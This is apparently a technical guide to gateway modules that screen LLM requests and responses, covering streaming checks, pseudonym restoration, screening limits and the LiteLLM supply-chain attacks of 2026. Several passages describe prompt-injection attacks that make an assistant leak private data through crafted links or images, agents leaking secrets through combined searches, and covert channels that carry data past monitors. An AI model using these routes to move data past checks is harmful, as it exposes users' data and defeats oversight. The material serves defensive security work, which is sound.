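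Controls on what an assistant reads can also fail. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a coding error that let Microsoft's office assistant use emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders in its answers, even when company policies excluded them because of their confidentiality labels. Customers first reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3. Microsoft reportedly said that nobody saw data they lacked permission to see. A separate check on responses would not have depended on the faulty code.

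Responses can also contain other users' data, because servers process many requests together and a programming error can mix them up. *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a flaw in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The flaw, fixed in version 0.27.0, could give one user part or all of another user's result. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-53923* describes another vLLM flaw that could expose data that earlier requests left in a processor's memory. In June 2026, some users of Claude's API said they had received answers to other people's prompts, according to the security company cside, but the cause is unconfirmed. A customer's module can flag names and keys that appear in neither the prompt nor the retrieved documents, but it cannot recognise every answer meant for someone else.

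Tool results are another source of secrets. An agent that reads a configuration file to fix a bug may repeat the database password in its explanation. The module usually receives tool results in the next request, but if the provider runs the tool, the password may first reach the module in the response.

### Links that send data out

A web address can carry data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of an address that ends with a private value, which the site's owner can read in the server's logs. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that tell the model to write such an address. If the response presents the address as an image, the application may load it automatically, which sends the data without the user clicking anything.

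Link previews have the same effect. PromptArmor, a security company, notes that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview when a message contains a link. Willison (2024) reports a remedy from the researcher Johann Rehberger: switching off previews for messages that an application posts to Slack.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two demonstrations in which a crafted email made an assistant send private data to an outside address. In one, the provider's own servers sent the request, so a customer's module could not have stopped it.

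A list of trusted sites reduces the risk of a link leaking private data but doesn't remove it, because many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's agents automatically fetch an address only if an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. An address that includes a user's private data is unlikely to be there. If an address isn't in the index, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. A company without such an index can remove images with outside addresses and turn unfamiliar links into plain text. The module has to do this before releasing the response, because the application may load images and links immediately.

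### Three ways to check a streamed answer

A module can hold a streamed answer until it has checked everything, hold back only the newest part, or release text immediately and cut the stream when it detects a problem. For a 1,000-token answer at 100 tokens a second, ignoring the time for the check itself, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Added wait for the first words | What can escape |
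|---|---|---|
| Hold the full answer | About 10 seconds | Only what the detector misses |
| Hold back a 50-token window | Half a second | Also the start of an item longer than 50 tokens |
| Release and cut off | None | Also everything sent before the cut |

By default, OpenAI's guardrail software holds the full answer until the checks finish, according to its guide *Streaming vs Blocking*. The wait is annoying in a chat but matters much less to an agent that needs the complete response before it can act. For agents and background jobs, the only added delay is the time the check takes.

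With a moving window, the module always holds back the newest W tokens. If the model writes r tokens a second, each token waits W / r seconds, so a 50-token window at 100 tokens a second adds half a second of delay. The delay does not build up, because the module releases the last tokens as soon as the answer ends and passes its final check.

If an item is longer than the window, the module can release part of it before the detector recognises it. Suppose a detector recognises an 80-token customer record only when the record is complete. By the time the last token arrives, the module has already released the first 30. The window should therefore be longer than the longest item the module has to stop, unless the detector can recognise the item from its beginning. Private key files, for example, usually start with a standard line.

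Many products check text in chunks instead. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, its software collects 200 tokens by default and checks them together with the last 50 from the previous chunk. Those 50 help it recognise an item split across two chunks, but the user has already received them. If a card number starts at the end of one chunk, the software may detect it only after sending the first digits. To prevent this, the module has to withhold the last 50 tokens of each chunk until it has checked the next one. Microsoft's gateway policy has no overlap between chunks unless the customer sets one, so it might miss a forbidden phrase split between two chunks.

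A module can also hold back only some of the text. *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, a proposal for the Drupal website system, describes a guardrail that starts holding text when it matches an opening pattern and checks it when a closing pattern arrives. Everything else streams without delay. This suits links and private keys, which have recognisable beginnings, but not confidential plans in ordinary prose. A Cisco gateway holds roughly the first 1,024 bytes, then scans again each time the text grows by at least 500 characters. It uses only pattern rules during the stream, because running a language model on every chunk would be slow.

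### Releasing first and cutting off later

NVIDIA's software sends each chunk before checking it unless the customer changes the setting. Microsoft and Amazon hold text for checking by default and offer immediate release as an option. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. A card number has 16 digits, so the user could receive the whole number long before the warning.

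Immediate release also rules out some remedies. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that its guardrails cannot mask sensitive data in this mode. Microsoft recommends that applications remove offending text from the screen after a warning, but this doesn't help if an image has already loaded or an agent has acted on the text. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* calls its version "detect-and-log, not prevention". This version is useful for measuring how often responses leak sensitive data, but a company that has to prevent leaks should hold the text until it has been checked.

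Some detectors try to act before harmful text is complete. *Streaming Content Monitor*, the detector in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), achieved at least 95% of the performance of full-answer detectors after reading 18% of the tokens on average. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a detector to forecast whether the rest of an answer will be harmful, and its smallest reported version missed 3.5% of harmful responses. Both target harmful content, which can often be predicted from the start of an answer, but a leaked account number may appear in the last sentence of an otherwise ordinary letter without any earlier sign.

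When the module cuts off a stream, the application needs a clear signal that the response is incomplete, as it does when a quota cuts an answer short. The module usually can't send an error code because it has already sent a success code. NVIDIA's software ends the stream with an error message, and Microsoft's model service gives "content_filter" as the reason for stopping. Microsoft's gateway policy simply stops forwarding text.

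### Three duties for any response check

Even an accurate detector does not protect anyone if the server applies its result to the wrong request or sends the text before the check finishes. *Language Model Security Modules* sets out three duties for the software around a detector:

- It must keep each piece of evidence with the request that produced it.
- It must record, for every request, whether each required check ran.
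- It must release no text before the checks that cover it have finished, and then follow their result.

Batching makes it hard to match evidence of harm to the right request. To save time, a server computes the next token for many requests in one pass, storing each request's numbers in a row of a shared table. When one request finishes, another can take its row. Suppose a detector has collected evidence of a harmful answer in row 7, and that request then moves to row 3. If the server stores the evidence by row number, it may release the harmful answer and instead refuse an innocent user whose request now occupies row 7. The researchers' design stores evidence under the request's identifier, starts each request with an empty record and deletes the record when the request ends.

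The second duty matters because fast servers may reuse earlier calculations or replay recorded operations without running the code that observes them. The design therefore distinguishes between a check that finished, one that failed, and one that never ran because the answer ended first. If a check is set to run after 64 tokens and the answer has only 40, the operator's policy determines whether the answer is released. If a check fails, the user receives a fixed refusal.

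To test the first duty, the researchers sent 852 prompts twice in each of 22 runs, while requests constantly joined and left the batch. In all 37,488 cases, the evidence and decision stayed with the right request. They then stored the evidence by row and stopped clearing it between requests. As a result, a policy that checked every token changed 904 of its 1,704 decisions and released 878 responses it had previously refused. A second policy, which verified that its checks had run, refused the affected requests instead.

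The researchers also tried 11 server configurations that their design does not support, and the server would not start with any of them. The current version does not support some methods that large services rely on, such as splitting one model across several processors.

The checks took little computation. The server kept at least 96.4% of its normal throughput with a 4-billion-parameter model, and between 98.6% and 99.4% with larger ones. However, throughput doesn't measure how long a user waits. The tested version held each answer until it was complete, so if an answer took 10 seconds to generate, the user would see nothing until then. The researchers say the design could also stream text if it held each token until the relevant checks finished.

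On a standard set of harmful requests, one policy cut the success rate from 39.4% to 3.3%, while false refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The tests did not cover leaks of personal data, conversations with several turns, retrieved documents or tool results. The results are good evidence for the three duties, but they do not show that the detectors would find a leaked password.

A gateway that screens text must meet the same requirements, although it handles separate streams instead of rows in a batch. If it reuses a memory buffer without clearing it, one customer's text can end up in another customer's answer.

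### Restoring stand-ins in a stream

If the module pseudonymises requests, it also has to put the original values back into the responses. *Teaching the Kiji Privacy Proxy to speak SSE* (Hapke and Cardozo, 2026) describes how Dataiku's open-source proxy does this for streamed responses.

Suppose the module has replaced "Maria Keller" with "Anna Berg", and the provider sends "Dear An" in one chunk and "na Berg," in the next. Searching each chunk separately would miss the stand-in, and the user would see the wrong name. The module should send "Dear " immediately but hold "An", because it could be the start of "Anna Berg". When "na Berg," arrives, the module joins the pieces, restores "Maria Keller" and sends the result. If the next chunk is "other customer" instead, it sends "Another customer" unchanged.

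Attic Security's *Why LLMs Hate Fake Data* describes a simpler method that always holds back the last 80 characters. At four characters per token and 100 tokens a second, this adds a delay of about 0.2 seconds. It works only if no stand-in is much longer than 80 characters, while the method in Kiji adapts to each stand-in's length.

The module must make all the replacements in a single pass. In an example from Hapke and Cardozo, "Nicole" stands in for Priya and "Priya" stands in for Claude. The model writes "Hi Nicole". If the module replaces one name after another, it may change "Nicole" to "Priya" and then change that "Priya" to "Claude", so the user sees "Hi Claude" instead of "Hi Priya". The error depends on the order of the replacements, so it may not appear in testing. A single pass from left to right, trying the longest stand-ins first, avoids the error because it never re-examines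 a name it has just restored.

At the end of the stream, the module must release any text it still holds, or the answer will lose its last few characters. The coding tool Codex also receives a complete copy of the answer at the end, and the stand-ins reappear if the proxy restores names only in the earlier chunks. Most of the bugs that Hapke and Cardozo found produced no error message, so they wrote a test for each.

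The module should screen the response before it restores the originals. At that point, a real customer's name is suspicious, because the module removed the names it found in the prompt. The detector has to ignore the known stand-ins, which also look like real names. The module should not restore originals inside web addresses. If an attacker has tricked the model into putting the stand-in "Anna Berg" in a link, restoring the name would send the customer's real name, "Maria Keller", to the attacker.

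### JSON and tool calls

Programs often ask a model for JSON, a text format with named fields and strict punctuation. Screening can break this format. For example, if the module changes `"salary": 52000` to `"salary": [REDACTED]`, the result is no longer valid JSON. Quotation marks around the replacement would fix the format, but a program that expects a number may still reject it. The module should read the JSON into separate fields, screen each value, and rebuild it. It can then check that the result still has the fields and types the application requires, and block the response if it does not.

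Reading the fields first also makes detection more reliable. The name "Müller" can appear in JSON as `M\u00fcller`, which a search of the raw text for "Müller" would miss. When the module restores a company name that contains quotation marks, it has to escape them, or they will end the field early.

The JSON of a tool call often arrives in fragments. The application normally can't run the call until it has all of them, so the module can hold the fragments until the call is complete with little added delay. The module should then check the tool's name and every value together, because a bank account number may be harmless in a call to the company's own payment system but not in one that emails an outsider.

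A mistake in restoring a tool call can do more harm than one in a chat reply. If the module fails to replace a realistic stand-in email address with the real one, the application may send a customer's letter to a stranger. Stand-in addresses should therefore use a domain reserved for examples, such as example.com, where no real person receives mail. When the module blocks a call, it should discard all the fragments and return an error in the format the application expects, so that the agent does not try to run an incomplete instruction.

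## What content screening misses

Some screening errors come from a weak detector, and a company can fix them by improving or replacing it. Others remain however good the detector is, because the text lacks the information needed to judge it or the module can't read the content.

### Errors that a better detector would fix

Many detectors fail on identifiers that their designers did not expect. Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, tested eight anonymisation tools on transcripts with Malaysian names, addresses, identity numbers and tax numbers. A language model then tried to identify the people from the remaining text. After OpenAI's Privacy Filter had processed the English transcripts, the model identified people in 18% of those that gave these details in their usual form and 59% of those that gave them in unusual forms. Presidio, Microsoft's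 open-source tool, removed most of the harmless text from the Malay transcripts but still left people identifiable in 40% of them.

The researchers used every tool as supplied, and they note that adding rules for Malaysian data or training the tools further could improve the weaker ones. A company can likewise add rules or train its tools for the countries where it has customers.

Better detectors can also tell apart items that look the same. Many tools flag every address, whether it belongs to a private person or a public office. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) added a second step in which a language model uses the whole table to decide whether a flagged column identifies anyone. This reduced false alarms, and recall reached 94%, compared with 63% for commercial tools. The test used tables, so the figures may not hold for ordinary prompts.

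### Confidential text with no name or number

Suppose an employee writes, "Make this sound calmer: the scan was bad news and I start treatment on Monday, so someone else will have to run the audit." The message discloses a serious illness without naming anyone, but the sender's account may identify the patient. If another employee asks which of two bottling companies would fit better with "our northern plants", the question suggests a planned merger. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle company information, lists merger targets, board minutes and restructuring plans among the material agents should protect.

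A language model may recognise that a subject is sensitive, but whether a disclosure does harm can depend on facts outside the text. Telkamp and Hulsebos give the example of a hospital's coordinates, which are usually harmless to publish but dangerous if the hospital is in a war zone.

One remedy is for the screening system to look up the organisation's own rules before it judges the data. In a trial with humanitarian datasets, the system found the data-sharing rules for the relevant country and gave them to a language model with a sample of the data. The model had to cite the rule behind each decision, and humanitarian data specialists found these explanations useful. A company could similarly give a list of confidential projects to a detector running on its own machines.

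A screening list will not include a decision that the board made this morning. For teams that regularly handle such matters, the best remedy is to route requests by source instead of content. The module can send every request from the mergers team to a self-hosted model.

### Facts that a model can infer

The sentence "My daughter takes her Abitur in the spring, and I still cycle along the Elbe to the shipyard" contains no personal name, date or address. But the Abitur is a German school-leaving exam that most pupils take at about 18, and Hamburg is a city on the Elbe with shipyards, so the writer is probably a middle-aged parent who works in Hamburg.

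Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, measured how much a model can infer after a tool has masked the identifiers. They used 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which mention about four people each on average. One tool masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, meaning details such as names that identify someone on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the masked judgments and listed each person's likely age, nationality, occupation and other attributes. The researchers calculated:

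protection = 1 − (facts inferred from the masked text) / (facts available in the original)

A partly correct answer, such as "California" for "Los Angeles", counted as half a fact. Protection was 33%, meaning the model recovered about two thirds of the personal facts even though almost every direct identifier was gone.

A detector built on GPT-4.1 raised protection to 67%, so better detection would close part of the gap. But it left the text less useful, with a usefulness score of 0.75 compared with 0.87 for the first tool. Some methods protected people unequally. When run with Claude Sonnet, a method that rewrites text to protect a single person protected 47% of the facts about the applicant but only 36% of the facts about everyone in the judgment. Similarly, a bank that screens a complaint letter only for its customer's details could expose a neighbour mentioned in the letter.

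These figures need some care because the score gives a person's sex as much weight as their name. The judgments are also public, so the model may have memorized some of them during training.

Inferring facts about someone is also easier than identifying them. Chew and colleagues tested English transcripts that contained only indirect clues, and counted a person as identified if the clues gave more than a one-in-five chance of picking them out. The attacking model identified 35% of the people from the original text, but only 2% after Presidio had processed it. *RAT-Bench* (2026), the American test they adapted, found that even the best tools were far from perfect when indirect clues could identify someone. Removing identifiers therefore lowers the risk but does not make a text anonymous, so a company should still treat the masked version as personal data.

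The best available remedy is to rewrite the revealing details. *GRASP* (2026) trains a small model to do this on a company's own machines. The model rewrites the text, tries to infer personal attributes from the result, and checks that the meaning is preserved. The sentence above might become "My child has exams soon, and I cycle to work." That works if the employee wants help with tone, but it is useless if the question is about the Abitur.

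### Harmless pieces that add up

A module that judges each request separately can miss what several requests disclose together. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an AI agent to combine a company's private documents with web searches. They then gave another model only the list of searches and asked it to work out the company's private information.

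In one example, the agent searched twice for information about a grocery chain's growth in online traffic in 2020. It found the answer, 15%, in a private document, then used that figure in a search on a different subject. No single search stated the chain's growth, but an observer who saw all three could work it out.

The researchers tried several remedies on Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Version of the agent | Tasks that leaked private information | Tasks completed |
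|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.0% | 48.7% |
| Trained only to complete tasks | 51.8% | 59.3% |
| Trained to complete tasks and avoid leaks | 6.5% | 58.1% |
| The same, with all names and similar items removed from searches | 1.1% | 52.6% |

Instructing the original agent to protect private information reduced leaks only to 25.5%, mainly by making it search less. Claude Opus 4.7, a stricter judge, found more leaks in a sample of 100 tasks, but training still cut the leak rate from 52.0% to 14.3%. The observer in these tests saw every search for a task in order, so someone who saw only some of the searches would usually learn less.

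A company that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but its module could adapt the penalty that Gurung and colleagues used in training. A small model estimates the probability that a set of searches leaks something, first without the newest searches and then with them:

added leakage = P(old and new searches) − max(P(old searches), 0.5)

If the old searches score 0.55 and the full set scores 0.90, the new searches add 0.35, and the module could hold them for review. A negative difference counts as zero. To make this comparison, the module has to keep a history for each task, which creates another store of sensitive data. It also has to receive the agent's web searches, which often take a different route from the agent's calls to the model.

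Even a complete history doesn't show what the observer already knows. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies a similar problem among groups of agents, in which each agent's answer is harmless alone but an outsider combines the answers with other knowledge. If leaking a fact would do serious damage, it is safer to keep the fact out of any task that needs outside searches.

### Content that the module cannot read

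If a customer attaches a photograph of a passport, a text detector has no text to check. The module can extract the text first, but it may misread a blurred page. One misread digit makes a card number fail its checksum, so on scanned pages the module should also flag numbers of the right length that fail the checksum. It should send pages it cannot read with confidence to a self-hosted model or a person.

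Live audio is harder to screen because transcription takes time. If the module forwards voice data as it arrives, as PayPal's does, screening the transcript could detect a leak but not prevent it. A call centre can avoid this problem for card numbers by having customers enter them on the telephone keypad, through a payment system that keeps the tones out of the call.

Content screening cannot read encrypted fields. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* explains that some providers send applications an encrypted copy of the model's private reasoning, which the application cannot read either. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that these encrypted blocks contained real personal data or credentials in 4.9% of 6,708 publicly shared sessions, although the researchers' attacks stopped working after the researchers warned the providers. A company should delete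 these blocks before it shares or archives a session, because cleaning the visible text leaves them unchanged.

The module should refuse other unreadable content by default and allow exceptions for particular applications. A design team may need to send drawings in an unusual format, but a service that summarises letters does not need encrypted attachments.

### The confinement problem

The limits described so far apply even when nobody intends to leak anything. Deliberate leaks by a program are a harder problem, which *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described long before language models. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. Even if the program can't access files or send messages, it could, for example, encode data in the amount of the bill that the owner has to receive.

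A choice among N possible outputs can carry up to log₂ N bits. A bill in whole cents from $0 to $10.23 has 1,024 possible values, so it can carry 10 bits. Restricting the bill to two fixed prices would reduce that to 1 bit, but some information can get through as long as the program can choose between at least two outputs.

Lampson thought complete confinement might be possible, but the customer would have to determine everything the program sends through such channels, for instance by calculating the bill from published prices. This works for a bill but not for a language model's answer, because a customer who could determine the answer in advance would not need the model. Lampson also suggested an easier alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is "to bound the capacity" of the hidden channels.

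A request control module can reduce hidden leaks by limiting volume. Suppose a compromised program can hide 100 bits in each answer. A sixteen-digit card number needs only about 53 bits, so one answer is enough to leak it. But at 1,000 answers a day, the program can leak only 12.5 KB a day, and a 100 MB database would take about 22 years. The volume limits described earlier can therefore protect a database or a model's weights, but the only dependable way to protect a small secret is to keep it away from any program that does not need it.

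Filters for harmful requests also have a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved that, for some specially constructed models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They assumed that a certain kind of slow-to-solve cryptographic puzzle exists.

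### Staff who switch to personal accounts

Strict blocking may push employees towards personal accounts, perhaps on phones that the company's network rules do not cover.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy and 61% had avoided revealing their use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, gives more direct evidence of rule-breaking. Some participants whose employers had banned AI used it secretly because they were unwilling to lose the productivity it gave them. They may have had more to lose from a ban than most employees, so the study doesn't show how common secret use is.

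There is also evidence that blocking is not the main reason employees use personal AI accounts. Netskope, a security company that sells controls for AI tools, says employees usually start with personal accounts long before their employer offers an approved tool. Netskope also found, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, that 90% of organisations now block at least one AI application, up from 80%. If blocking were the main cause, the use of personal accounts should have risen too, but ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that it has declined. Still, 47% of people who use generative AI at work use personal accounts at least some of the time. Gomez (2026), in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, reports that nearly half of workplace AI conversations take place in personal accounts.

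These figures don't establish whether blocking increases the use of personal accounts. Many companies introduced approved tools during the same period, which could have reduced that use even if blocking increased it. The surveys also cover bans on whole applications, while a module usually blocks individual prompts. A company can get better evidence by introducing strict blocking in half its departments and comparing how often each half tries to connect to outside AI services. This comparison will still miss what people do on their own phones, so the company should also survey employees anonymously.

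The best remedy is to give employees a permitted way to finish the task, such as the redaction or self-hosted model described earlier.

### What screening still prevents

Most employees who disclose personal data to a model make no attempt to hide it. They paste in a customer's letter without noticing the account number at the bottom, which a detector is good at finding. In tests by Chew and colleagues, the attacking model could identify the person in 96% of the English transcripts that stated personal details openly. The best tool, a set of instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced that to 23% and left most of the wording intact. To screen prompts this way, a company would need a comparable model on its own machines. Presidio can already run there, and it reduced the share to 45% even without any Malaysian rules.

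## Securing the module, its keys and its logs

Routing all traffic through one module lets a company set limits and withdraw keys in one place, but it also increases what an attacker can steal in a single break-in. If forty applications each hold a provider key, breaking into one of them exposes only that key, while breaking into a module that holds the keys for all of them may expose all forty, along with every prompt and response that passes through. Sasidharan and colleagues list this among the limitations of PayPal's gateway and conclude that the gateway has to be as secure as the most sensitive workload it serves.

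The LiteLLM gateway has had the best-documented failures. According to Shriki, it is present in about a third of cloud environments. Attackers put malicious code into its releases twice in 2026.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy in the build system that tests and publishes each release. In late February an attacker stole an access token from the Trivy project. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, then replaced the project's credentials, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new ones. On March 19 a criminal group called TeamPCP replaced most versions of Trivy's add-on for automated builds with copies that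 stole credentials. The copies then ran the real scan, so the output looked normal, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons why the scanner could take LiteLLM's publishing credentials:

- The build system did not pin Trivy, meaning that it did not insist on one exact version.
- All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for the publishing step.
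- The publishing credentials were long-lived and sat in environment variables, which are settings that programs in the same environment can read.

On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public site that distributes most Python packages. Version 1.82.7 ran its hidden code when the proxy started. Version 1.82.8, uploaded 13 minutes later, also ran the hidden code whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM.

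According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, and keys for logging in to other servers. It sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address the attackers had registered the day before. Trend Micro counted more than 50 categories of secret and found a backdoor that checked for new instructions about every 50 minutes.

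LiteLLM reports that the versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, while Trend Micro says about three hours. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems, and that longer period is safer to use.

The attack was discovered by accident, because a bug in the malicious code started so many processes that machines crashed. One belonged to a researcher who was testing a plug-in for a coding tool, and the plug-in had installed LiteLLM without his asking for it. Companies that ran the proxy from LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image used pinned versions. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the releases may also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands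 of automated build systems.

LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine, look for a file called litellm_init.pth, search their build records for the two versions, and pin a safe one. Uninstalling the package did not remove the backdoor, so the security company Sonatype said rebuilding the machine might be safest. Rebuilding should come before replacing the credentials, because a backdoor still running on the machine can steal the new ones too.

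### The second compromise, in October

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a key for an internal AI agent platform, which LiteLLM accidentally published on May 27. Staff quickly removed the file containing the key and noted that they had to revoke it, but they never did. On October 10, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token for GitHub, the service that stores LiteLLM's code. The platform needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the account's owner and gave control of every project.

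The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. To publish fixes faster, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker redirected the release system to a malicious copy of the code, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The owner's token could have removed the approval rule anyway.

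On October 21 LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. It stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and the Docker images for almost an hour longer. This time Docker users were exposed. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the "latest" and "main-stable" tags pointed to infected images, and that the malware also took provider keys from the proxy's database.

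*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. The number of victims is probably lower, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

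### Flaws in the gateway's own code

Attackers can exploit a flaw in the gateway without needing a malicious release. Shriki describes one in LiteLLM's login check for tool connections. When the check rejected a credential, the gateway still let the request continue, in case the credential was meant for an outside service. Any invented credential therefore worked. Wiz's decoy servers recorded attackers using this flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws under attack.

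Another feature let administrators upload screening rules as Python code, which the gateway ran with full control of the machine. On public gateways that accepted the default key or required no login, anyone could act as an administrator. LiteLLM has released fixes for both flaws. A third feature lets administrators forward requests to any address, including internal ones that supply the machine's cloud credentials. LiteLLM left this feature unchanged because it does not consider this a vulnerability.

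LiteLLM has published advisories for other flaws in its login and key checks:

| Flaw | Who was exposed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35030: login bypass | Deployments that had turned on sign-in with JWTs, a kind of signed pass | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208: database commands hidden in input could reach the database through the key check | Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-48710: a forged header could open management functions | Deployments that met three specific conditions | 1.84.0 |

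After the March compromise, LiteLLM recommended versions 1.82.6 and 1.83.0 as safe. Both contained the second flaw in the table, so a company that pinned either one and stopped updating remained exposed.

Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reported more flaws in LiteLLM on October 15. The security company Trail of Bits later finished a review of the code, and LiteLLM announced three to four weeks of further fixes. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, argue that attackers with AI agents can use a public fix to work out an attack before users have upgraded, so LiteLLM now distributes the most severe fixes privately first. That protects the companies with early access, but everyone else runs the flawed version for longer.

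LiteLLM is popular and its code is public, so researchers examine it closely. A product with no published flaws may have had less scrutiny, so LiteLLM's long list of published flaws does not show that other gateways are safer.

### Which defences would have helped

For a company that runs a gateway, the usual defences compare as follows:

| Defence | Malicious releases | Flaws in the gateway |
|---|---|---|
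| Pinned and verified versions | Strong, if the company also waits before updating | None, and they can delay fixes |
| Short-lived keys fetched at run time | Partial | Partial |
| Restricted outbound connections | Strong on the module's own server | Partial |
| Separate duties for changes | Little, unless the publisher also has them | Limits what one stolen administrator account can do |
| Small code base | Little | Strong |

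**Pinned and verified versions.** OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Hijacks LiteLLM's PyPI Package* (2026) points out that neither of the malicious March versions existed on LiteLLM's GitHub page, which a company could have noticed. The malicious October release carried a valid signature, so verification alone would not have caught it. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, but an attacker who controls the release system could probably still obtain a valid signature. Waiting a week before installing routine updates would have avoided both the March and October releases, which were gone within hours. Urgent security fixes should be installed sooner, after someone reviews the changes. A company should also pin Docker images by their fingerprint, because a publisher can move a label such as "latest" to a different image.

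**Short-lived keys.** The module's identity should be able to read only the secrets it needs, even if the module reads its keys from a secret store at run time, as PayPal's gateway does. The March malware used any AWS credentials it found to list and read the contents of Amazon's secret store. A one-hour credential stolen at the moment of the October upload would have expired before the attacker's tests, though a backdoor could have stolen its replacement.

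**Restricted outbound connections.** The module needs to connect to the model providers, its database, the secret store and the log system. A rule that allows only those addresses would have blocked the sites that received the stolen data in both attacks. A list of known bad sites could not have included an address registered the day before. The rule should match complete addresses, because the March backdoor used checkmarx.zone, which imitates the name of a real security company. The rule does not protect developers' laptops or build systems, which also installed the package, and a careful attacker could still send data to an account at an approved provider.

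Duties should be separated so that nobody can approve their own policy change, as at PayPal. An approval can be tied to the exact text the approver saw, so that the system detects later edits. But October showed that a two-person rule fails when one attacker holds both people's tokens. Approvers should confirm with a physical device, and any attempt to switch the rule off should raise an alarm outside the system the rule protects.

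**A small code base.** PayPal's gateway and its supporting services have about 52,000 lines of code, plus 35,000 lines of tests, not counting Envoy or other outside software. Even this system is too large for anyone to check completely, but a company can reduce its exposure by turning off features it does not use. It should turn off uploaded code first, because that feature lets an administrator alter the module while it runs, which breaks the tamper-proof requirement.

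### What to keep in the logs

A log of prompts is a second copy of the data that screening is meant to protect, and some resellers have read customers' prompts through their logs. Logs can also expose the module's keys. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug that copied callers' API keys into spending records and monitoring data when a custom screening rule returned the whole request. Administrators could see the keys in the spending records, and anyone with access to the monitoring system could see them there. Requests still worked normally, so nothing looked wrong, and LiteLLM does not know how long the problem lasted. A module should log only approved fields, which is safer than logging everything and trying to remove the secrets.

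There are three main levels of detail. No standard sets the retention periods, so these are suggested starting points:

| What the log contains | What an investigator can do | Keep for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only: caller, time, model, tokens, cost and the module's decision | Trace a stolen key or runaway program, but not establish what it disclosed | One year | Security and operations staff |
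| Redacted text | Also follow an agent's steps and find the cause of false alarms, but often not identify whose data leaked | 30 days | A small trained team |
| Full text | Establish exactly what left and whom to notify | 7 days | Two named investigators, with a second person's approval |

Companies should keep metadata longest because they often discover break-ins late. In LiteLLM's case, a 90-day log would have held no records from May or June by the time the attacker first used the key in October. They should keep text for a much shorter period because a thief who copies the log gets everything in it. At PayPal's volume, roughly 800 GB of text a day, a 30-day log would hold 24 TB and a 7-day log 5.6 TB. When an incident begins, the company should suspend automatic deletion of the relevant records.

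Redacted logs are still sensitive, because a detector that finds 90% of sensitive prompts lets the other 10% into the log unchanged. For most applications, logging only metadata is enough. Redacted text is worth keeping for agents, because their mistakes are hard to reconstruct without it. Full text is worth keeping only for applications under investigation.

A company that keeps only metadata can still check whether someone sent a particular document if the module stores a fingerprint of each attachment. The fingerprint should depend on a secret key, because otherwise a thief could compute fingerprints for every possible card number and look for matches.

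The logs should go to a separate system where the module's administrators cannot change or delete them. If the logs stay on the module, an attacker who takes it over can erase the evidence.

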